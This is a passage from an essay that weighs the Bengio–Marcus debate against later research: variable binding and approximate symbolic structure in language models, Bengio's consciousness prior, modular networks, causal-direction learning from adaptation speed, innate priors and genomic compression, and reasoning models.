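Attention was unnecessary. The plain multilayer network switched 100% of the time in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Both types of network also scored 100% on a separate binding task, in which the correct answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Varied data mattered more than architecture, which counts against the view that attention was the missing symbolic ingredient. But these were small networks on artificial tasks, the transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages, and Li and Webb do not know how the plain network succeeds without attention.

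Other studies suggest that language models bind in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) investigates the errors models make when they retrieve an item by its place in a list, which become a problem as the list grows. It proposes that models also use the item's partner or a pointer to the item itself. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that all the uses of a variable cluster together inside a transformer, whatever the surrounding code. This is weaker evidence than a swap, because the researchers first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's identity, which made some clustering inevitable.

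### Approximate symbols

The broadest study is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the problem that if a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. In 1990, Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, published a scheme that avoids this by assigning a vector to each role too. It multiplies every number in the vector for "cats" by every number in the vector for "subject", does the same for each other word and its role, and adds up the results, so the two sentences get different totals.

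McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal states of seven language models and of smaller networks trained to copy or rearrange lists. They could often replace a network's own representation with the formula's output without much changing its behaviour. The formula is restrictive enough to fail when the roles are poorly chosen. For networks that reversed lists, it worked almost perfectly when the roles were positions counted from both ends, but poorly when they were counted only from the left. The researchers could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence, for example by moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. Such edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

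McCoy and colleagues consider whether their findings are a victory for symbols and conclude that they support neither traditional camp. Eliminativists hold that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, which is hard to maintain if networks keep developing them. Implementationalists hold that a successful network must contain a true symbol system, in which case the edits should work every time. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's "limitivism", the view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's internal states. It was right 71% of the time with the real states and 96% with the tidier versions produced by the formula, as if the model contained a blurred copy of a symbolic structure.

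On a strict reading of the mapping test, Marcus has not won, because the parts do not map perfectly. He has not lost either, and his prediction that capable systems would contain some mechanism for variable binding looks good. Bengio's prediction looks at least as good, because the networks learned symbol-like computation from data, using vectors, and the result was approximate, as he expected.

A network that develops symbolic structure does not automatically gain the reliability that Marcus wanted from symbols. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop symbolic structure only for the combinations in its training data. Language models also train on far more language than any child hears, and McCoy and colleagues think that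 learning from as little as a child hears might require some symbolic machinery from the start.

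## Causality, System 2 reasoning and built-in knowledge

Bengio and Marcus also disagreed about how much should be built into an AI system before it starts to learn, although both complained that machine learning still struggled with cases outside the training distribution. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) made this point in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, which Bengio assigned for the debate. Two months later, Marcus quoted their sentence as a fair statement of a key weakness. In their 2021 lecture, Bengio and colleagues predicted that larger systems would work a lot better but still have "fundamental deficiencies", including this one.

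Bengio described what deep learning lacked in terms of System 1 and System 2, the fast and slow kinds of thinking that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished. Recognising an object is a System 1 task. A driver in a city with unfamiliar traffic rules uses System 2 to recombine existing skills in a new way, and the new routine becomes automatic with practice. Bengio thought deep learning already did System 1 tasks well, and three of the papers on his reading list suggest how it might also do System 2 tasks.

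### A few concepts at a time

At any moment, people are aware of only a few things their brains are processing. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) suggested building that restriction into a network. He used "consciousness" to mean only what a person is attending to and can report, and left subjective experience aside. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) connects the idea with System 2 and quotes Bengio's later remark that typical System 2 tasks "require a sequence of conscious steps".

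In the proposed design, one part of the network turns observations into a very long vector that represents all the system's current information about its situation. A second part uses attention to pick out a few elements of that vector and combines them into a short one, the "conscious state", or thought. This state also depends on the previous one, so one thought can lead to another, and on random noise, so the system can explore different thoughts. A third part later compares the thought with new observations and estimates whether it was true. Training would then favour concepts that can be combined, a few at a time, into useful statements.

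Bengio gives the example of a pile of blocks that might fall off a table. People can often predict whether the pile will fall, but predicting every pixel of the scene afterward is practically impossible. A system that thinks in a few concepts can predict whether the pile will fall without having to predict the pixels.

Each fact or rule in symbolic AI also involves a few concepts, and Bengio hoped that his scheme would help connect the two traditions. But he did not want to return to symbolic forms of knowledge, because he thought a conscious state can hold more than a sentence or a rule can. He also did not know what objective the network should use to learn what to attend to, which left a large gap in the design. If it maximised the accuracy of its predictions, it would choose things that are trivially easy to predict. The 2017 paper contains no experiments.

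### Modules that seldom interact

Two balls rolling across a table affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary network connects everything to everything, so it has to learn from data that most of the connections between its descriptions of the two balls should be zero. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), which Bengio co-wrote, builds in the separation by dividing a network into modules, each with its own weights and memory. At every time step, an attention mechanism scores how relevant the input is to each module, and only the few highest-scoring modules update their memories. Those modules can also read the memories of the others.

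The paper compares the items that modules read to variables in a programming language, where each item's key serves as its name. This resembles passing variables by name, which Marcus had welcomed as a sign that the dispute was easing.

In one test, Goyal and colleagues had networks read a short string of characters, then a run of blanks, and then reproduce the string. They trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while a transformer's rose to 0.54. The error of an LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory, rose to at least 3.56. After training on four bouncing balls, the modular network also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM with the same training.

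Results on handwritten digits were more mixed. The networks trained on 14-by-14-pixel images, which they read as sequences, and then had to classify larger versions.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The best modular network performed better than the transformer after the change but still lost more than half its accuracy, although a person can read a larger picture of a 7 just as easily. With one more module active, the advantage over the transformer disappeared. Modularity can help a network generalise, but here the benefit depended on a setting that the designers had to choose.

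### Telling cause from effect

The third proposal is a way to find out which of two things causes the other. Rain makes people open umbrellas, but records of how often the two occur together cannot generally show which is the cause, because a model can describe them equally well in either order. It can store how often it rains and how often people use umbrellas in each kind of weather, or how often people use umbrellas and how often it is raining when they do and when they don't. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues saw that the two descriptions behave differently when circumstances change.

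Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people use umbrellas on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Umbrellas then appear on 26% of days, and 69% of those days are wet. In a rainier season, it rains on 50% of days, but people keep the same habits. A model that treats rain as the cause has to change one number, the share of days with rain, from 20% to 50%. A model that treats umbrellas as the cause has to change all three of its numbers. The share of days with umbrellas rises from 26% to 50%, the share of umbrella days that are wet rises from 69% to 90%, and the share of umbrella-free days that are wet rises from 3% to 10%.

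The gap widens when the variables have more values. Suppose A causes B, each has 10 possible values, and only the distribution of A changes. A distribution over 10 values has 9 free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A table with one such distribution for each value of the other variable has 10 × 9 = 90 free parameters.

| | Correct model (A causes B) | Reversed model (B causes A) |
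|---|---|---|
| First part | Distribution of A: 9, all to relearn | Distribution of B: 9, all to relearn |
| Second part | B for each value of A: 90, unchanged | A for each value of B: 90, all to relearn |
| Total to relearn | 9 | Up to 99 |

For variables with N values, the model with the correct causal direction must change N − 1 parameters, while the model with the wrong direction must change N² − 1. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it must change, so the correct model should adapt sooner. A system could try both directions and prefer the one that adapts faster.

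Bengio, Deleu and colleagues ran this case 10,000 times on artificial data. The correct model adapted faster, with its greatest lead over the first 10 to 20 new examples. Both models eventually performed equally well, so the correct one can be identified only from the brief period after each change. In a second experiment, a program started by giving each direction a 50% probability. After every change, it raised the probability of the direction whose model had better predicted the new data. Within 500 changes, it gave the correct direction a probability of almost 100%, with either 10 or 100 values.

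The paper calls this "only a first step", and most of its experiments involve just two variables. It also acknowledges that the advantage would have been smaller if the link between A and B had changed instead of A itself. A 2020 follow-up by Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, showed that the advantage could disappear altogether. It considered changes to the effect, as if a city began handing out umbrellas at random whatever the weather. The correct model then has slightly fewer parameters to relearn than the reversed one (380 against 399 when each variable has 20 possible values). But speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move. In one of the two main settings, the one Bengio had used in 2019, the reversed model's parameters usually had less far to move, and it adapted faster.

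Le Priol and colleagues describe this as "falsifying the initial hypothesis". The method still worked when the cause changed, and in the 2019 setting the correct model also did better on average when both kinds of change were equally common. But a system needs information about what has changed to determine whether the result is reliable. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later found only "slightly faster adaptation" for causal models than for other modular models, a much smaller advantage than 9 against 99 might suggest.

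### Marcus's reply

Marcus wrote in February 2020 that he was "quite sympathetic" to the work on modules and causal direction, but that "stronger medicine may be needed". In a footnote, he guessed that bringing causality into deep learning would fail without some innate constraint on how a system represents and manipulates causal knowledge, and that such a constraint would probably lead to hybrid systems.

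His example of causal knowledge shows why he wanted more. If someone breaks a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. People apply this rule to bottles of any size or colour and to drinks they have never heard of. But GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completed a sentence about breaking a glass bottle of water by predicting that the water "will probably roll".

The umbrella learner is far from learning such a rule. It is given two variables, each with a fixed list of values, and only has to find which one causes the other. It does not have to discover that the world contains bottles, or that bottles have contents. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues recognised that a real system receives pixels and sounds rather than labelled causes, and they tried a first version of that problem. They used a rotation to mix two variables, and the learner recovered them by finding a single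 angle. Given the evidence in 2020, Marcus had good reason to doubt that these methods would suffice.

Marcus's guess about innate constraints is harder to judge because Bengio's methods already contain some. The causal learner assumes that a change usually affects only one or a few mechanisms, and the modular network is built with separate modules. The 2019 paper states that a learner cannot transfer what it knows to an unrelated distribution without any assumptions. Bengio therefore accepted that a learner needs priors, but he and Marcus disagreed about how large they should be and what they should contain.

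### Three lines of code

Marcus reports that Bengio said in the debate that engineers could reasonably build in convolution, the reuse of one small set of weights at every position, because it takes only "three lines of code". He also reports that Bengio was wary of going far beyond that, especially if a prior took more than a few bits of information to specify.

Marcus drew the opposite lesson from convolution. He argued that if one prior had helped so much, researchers should look for others, above all basic frameworks for space, time and causality. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he had written a set of logical axioms about containers, such as that two distinct objects cannot overlap in space. A system might use general principles like these to work out that water in an unfamiliar kettle with its lid on can come out only through the spout. He suggested that some of the axioms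 could be innate and the system could learn the rest, although he knew of no system that could learn such axioms.

Marcus also thought that researchers understated how much they already built in. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argued that DeepMind exaggerated when it described its Go programs as starting from a blank slate. People had written the programs' tree search, for example.

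Marcus answered Bengio's worry about bits with two points about genetics. He wrote that more than 90% of the human genome is active in brain development, and that the genome is a compressed set of instructions that can build detailed structure from a modest number of genes. The first point is weak because many genes that are active in the brain do routine work that all cells need, so the percentage does not measure innate knowledge.

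The point about compression is stronger. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Yet the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it must encode rules for wiring the brain instead. According to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a full description of the cortex's wiring might need at least 10¹⁵.

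These figures partly support each man's argument. Three lines of code hold perhaps a thousand bits, and the genome can hold about a million times as much, although it must also build the rest of the body. Biology therefore gives no reason to limit innate structure to convolution. But the genome is about a million times too small to specify the finished cortex, so whatever is innate must be compact and general compared with what the brain eventually contains. Zador's example is the brain's map of space. Rats are born with a tendency to form one, but each rat has to learn the places on it.

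Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether a compact code can encode a useful ability. They trained a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a larger network that reads handwritten digits. The small network had 322 times fewer parameters than the larger one, which reached 94% accuracy before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, the starting accuracy was still 79%. A prior with a short description can therefore have large effects, so counting its bits, as Bengio reportedly did, is a poor way to judge it.

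The same experiments give less support to Marcus's main reason for wanting priors, which was that the more a system knows at the outset, the more easily it learns the rest. On a harder set of photographs, the compressed networks began well ahead of networks that started from random weights, but then learned no faster. When the digit reader had to learn to classify clothes instead, its inherited weights slowed it down slightly. A new network that read house numbers benefited somewhat from inheriting only the first layers of a network trained on the photographs. Those layers detect general features of images, so the result suggests that a prior helps with new tasks when it is general enough to fit them.

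Genetics also leaves open whether people should write the prior or an optimisation process should find it. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model that evolution built and each individual inherits. Shuvaev and colleagues found their compact code by training, as did *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026). The 2026 paper reports networks that performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible. None of this work required hand-written axioms about containers. It supports Marcus's view that a learner can begin with a great deal of structure, and it fits Bengio's preference for getting that structure from an optimisation process.

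Bengio's later statements bring him even closer to Marcus's position. The 2021 lecture discusses how to build in priors suggested by System 2 and by neuroscience, and mentions that the ability to discover causes may be a basic property of the human brain. Marcus had named causality as one of his three innate frameworks. But the priors in the lecture are still assumptions meant to help a network learn about the world, whereas Marcus also wanted to give the network some of that knowledge directly.

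### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. This has the form of System 2 thinking. In 2021, Bengio and his co-authors had described deep learning for tasks that require such thinking as "still in its infancy". These models' progress in mathematics and programming supports his expectation that networks could learn to reason in steps.

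It is much weaker evidence for Bengio's three proposals. Developers usually train a transformer on a huge amount of text and then reward it for reaching correct answers, without using the modules of Goyal and colleagues or searching for causal direction. The model's written steps resemble the consciousness prior in that each sentence involves only a few concepts, but Bengio wanted thoughts that could hold more than a sentence can.

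The same progress counts against Marcus's suspicion that initial frameworks for space, time and causality were a prerequisite for "any serious progress towards robust intelligence", because engineers did not write such frameworks into these models. Marcus could reply that the models are not robust, and their failures on the Tower of Hanoi would support that. But neither those failures nor the gains from running code are direct evidence about innate knowledge of space, time or causality.

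Causal reasoning is especially hard to judge in a model that has learned from text. People have written down many statements about what causes what, so a model can correctly answer that rain leads to umbrellas without having worked out the direction of causation from data. To test Bengio's kind of causal learning, researchers would have to invent the variables, change one of them and count how many examples the model needs to adjust. Marcus's 2020 paper suggests a different test. He imagined a new gadget called a Framulator and observed that people would quickly learn what it did and how to turn it on and off.
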